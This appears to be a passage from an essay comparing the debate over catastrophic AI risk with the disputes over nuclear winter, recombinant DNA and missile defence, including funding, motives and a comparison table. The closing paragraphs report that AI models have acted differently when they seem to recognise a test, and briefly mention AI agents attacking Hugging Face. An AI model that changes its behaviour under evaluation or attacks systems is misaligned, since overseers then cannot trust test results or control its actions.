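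Other critics had no such stake. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Both remarks appear in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post hostile to the theory. Emanuel is still hard to dismiss as a merchant of doubt, because he later became a prominent defender of climate science.

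Critics of the nuclear winter theory objected partly to how it was publicized. It reached the public through Sagan's article in the Sunday magazine *Parade* and a conference in Washington, weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites one participant's guess that the invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters couldn't cover the fighting and needed another story. Sagan raised the possibility of human extinction. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* (1983) that the findings made it necessary to cut arsenals to a small percentage of their size, and put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at between 500 and 2,000 warheads.

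Governments also used the theory to support policies they already favoured. The Soviet Union declared nuclear winter proven and said that the United States should therefore accept Soviet arms-control proposals, though there was no public sign that it had changed its own war plans. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in favour of missile defence, and the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence.

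Judging the dispute by motives would have misled a reader in 1986, whichever side they distrusted. A reader who dismissed the critics as militarists would have believed the mistaken forecast of −20 °C, while one who dismissed Sagan as a campaigner would have believed that the danger had vanished, when even a 10-degree drop in July would ruin harvests across the northern hemisphere.

### Four decades of modelling

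In January 1990, Turco, Toon and colleagues published *Climate and Smoke*, a reassessment of their 1983 calculations. They expected land in the northern mid-latitudes to cool by an average of 10 to 20 degrees in midsummer, with falls of up to 35 degrees in places and frost in some regions. They considered this only a minor change, because the 1983 calculations had put the average cooling of land at 10 to 25 degrees and the cooling of continental interiors at 30 to 35. The −20 °C in the 1983 baseline was a temperature, not a drop in temperature, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.

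Their inputs had changed much more. Their estimates of some fuels, such as construction timber, were a third to a half of the earliest figures. They assumed that rain would remove less of the soot and that fires would produce five or six times as much of it per tonne of fuel. They reported that these changes largely cancelled out. That may be true, but a result that holds only because large errors offset each other gives little reason to trust any one of the inputs.

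Research almost stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when a group that included Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would cool the world by about 1.25 degrees for years and reduce rainfall by a tenth. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, simulated the same war with a climate model that Toon and Robock's group had also used. They found no nuclear winter effect. The two groups disagreed about the fires. The Los Alamos team assumed less fuel and no firestorm to lift the smoke above the rain clouds. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulated fire was not typical of how a densely populated city would burn.

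Ross argues that positions in this dispute follow employers, with university scientists finding severe effects and weapons laboratories playing them down. He faults the laboratories for not collaborating with outside researchers. The pattern is real but imperfect. A 2020 study from Livermore, also a weapons laboratory, found that the smoke would rise higher and cool the climate more than Los Alamos had calculated, though the effect would fade sooner than the university group thought. The university side also has sponsors with views of their own. Scouras and colleagues list Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and Open Philanthropy among the funders of recent studies, and several of the resulting papers end by recommending disarmament.

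Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee set out four scenarios, ranging from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, and followed the effects from the explosions through fire, smoke and climate to food supplies and society. It did no modelling and didn't say how much cooling each scenario would cause. It found that uncertainty accumulates at each step and is greatest for the fires and for human behaviour. It asked government agencies to organise systematic comparisons between models, as climate scientists have done for decades.

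Forty-two years after the first paper, an official panel still couldn't put a number on the danger, but its members didn't conclude that it was small. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is also a long chain of uncertain steps, and a similar committee would probably have as much trouble estimating the probability.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another, and to grow the product in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. When colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, he postponed the experiment.

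In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter in *Science* calling for a voluntary moratorium on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on inserting DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses. The signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique. The group had no example of harm to point to, and they asked their own laboratories to stop along with everyone else's. Researchers around the world seem to have complied.

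About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The group still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

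Researchers could then test the fear directly. They put DNA from a virus that easily infects mice into the standard laboratory strain of the bacteria and, under strict containment, gave the bacteria to mice. The altered bacteria almost never caused an infection. Other work showed that the strain had lost much of its ability to live in the human gut. The government began to relax its rules within about three years, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed no advance approval.

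Some biologists had always thought the fears were exaggerated, and Watson came to regret signing the letter. Others thought the precautions were too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard for months, and some scientists objected that the organisers of Asilomar had left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. These critics were not contrarians, because there was no consensus to reject.

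The people who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were leading researchers in their own field, as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are in AI. AI researchers have deliberately copied the precedent. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI, none of them enforceable. The institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause resembled Berg's moratorium, but AI companies ignored it. Berg's group had asked for much less, a halt to two kinds of experiment, and most of the scientists it asked depended on public grants.

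Sceptics can take some comfort that the worst fears proved unfounded, but that doesn't show the warnings were foolish. Nobody knew in 1974 whether the fears were justified, and the moratorium delayed a few kinds of experiment by less than a year.

### Would missile defence have worked?

The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, set off a dispute about a system that didn't exist. Weinberg had counted large engineering projects as partly trans-scientific, because nobody can build a full-sized prototype of a great dam and test it for a century. A missile shield was even harder to test, since it would have to work the first time against an enemy trying to defeat it. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an official advisory panel in 1985, arguing that nobody could trust the software without a realistic test, which only a war could provide. In 1987 a study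 group of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work as a missile defense. The Marshall Institute argued that its side of the debate deserved equal time. It had a better claim to equal time on the shield's feasibility than it later had on climate, because its opponents were also making a judgement about an unbuilt system, though with much stronger technical support. Reagan's successors gave up the original plan, so nobody ever tested whether it would work. Both sides of the AI dispute can use this case. People who doubt that superintelligence is feasible resemble the physicists who doubted the shield, while safety researchers who say that nobody could test such a system in advance are repeating Parnas's argument.

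### The cases compared

| Dispute | Stage of the evidence | Who warned | Who doubted | Where the money lay | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Measured warming and a well-tested physical theory | Climate scientists | A few eminent outsiders | Fossil-fuel companies and conservative foundations paid for doubt | Scientists agree on the cause, and governments still dispute the remedy |
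| Nuclear winter | Models of an event that has never happened | Atmospheric scientists and Sagan | Weapons scientists, Marshall Institute allies and some independent climatologists | Weapons laboratories gained from the arms build-up; governments and later foundations paid for research | Still open, though many later estimates were milder than in 1983 |
| Recombinant DNA | No known harm, but experiments were possible | The biologists doing the work | Other biologists | Mostly public grants, with biotechnology companies from 1976 | Tests were reassuring and the government relaxed its rules |
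| Missile defence | Early designs for an unbuilt system | Physicists and computer scientists who expected it to fail or to upset the nuclear balance | The Reagan administration and the Marshall Institute | Contractors and laboratories gained from building it | The government dropped the original plan |
| Catastrophic AI risk | Tests of present systems, and arguments about future ones | Leading AI researchers and some heads of AI companies | Other leading AI researchers, investors and some heads of AI companies | Industry money on both sides, with foundations supporting safety research | Unresolved |

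The evidence on AI risk is at a stage more like nuclear winter's than climate change's. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares the hazards themselves. It argues that people who compare AI with nuclear war imagine one sudden blow, whereas AI is more likely to disrupt societies through complex and uncertain chains of effects, as a nuclear winter would. Its argument is about which dangers deserve attention, and someone who expects a rapid AI takeover would reject it.

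Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell the technology that they warn could be dangerous, which sets them apart from the scientists in the older cases. Sagan's group didn't sell nuclear weapons. The biologists who wrote the 1974 letter were restricting their own work, and some of them profited from it only later. One of them, Boyer, co-founded Genentech, the first major genetic engineering company, in 1976. Regulators also have less leverage over the AI companies than the National Institutes of Health had over biologists, because the companies don't depend on government grants.

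AI evidence also changes much faster. Estimates of nuclear winter have changed over decades, and only because the models used to produce them changed. In 1979, biologists were testing much the same strain of bacteria that had worried them in 1974, so the reassuring results applied to the work they wanted to do. AI developers may have replaced a model by the time outsiders finish studying it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report was only five months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

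Faster evidence strengthens the case for waiting only if tests of current AI systems show how future ones will behave. Bacteria can't tell that they are in an experiment, but researchers have seen AI models act differently when they appear to recognise a test. Reassuring test results would therefore be weaker evidence about AI than the mouse experiments were about recombinant DNA.
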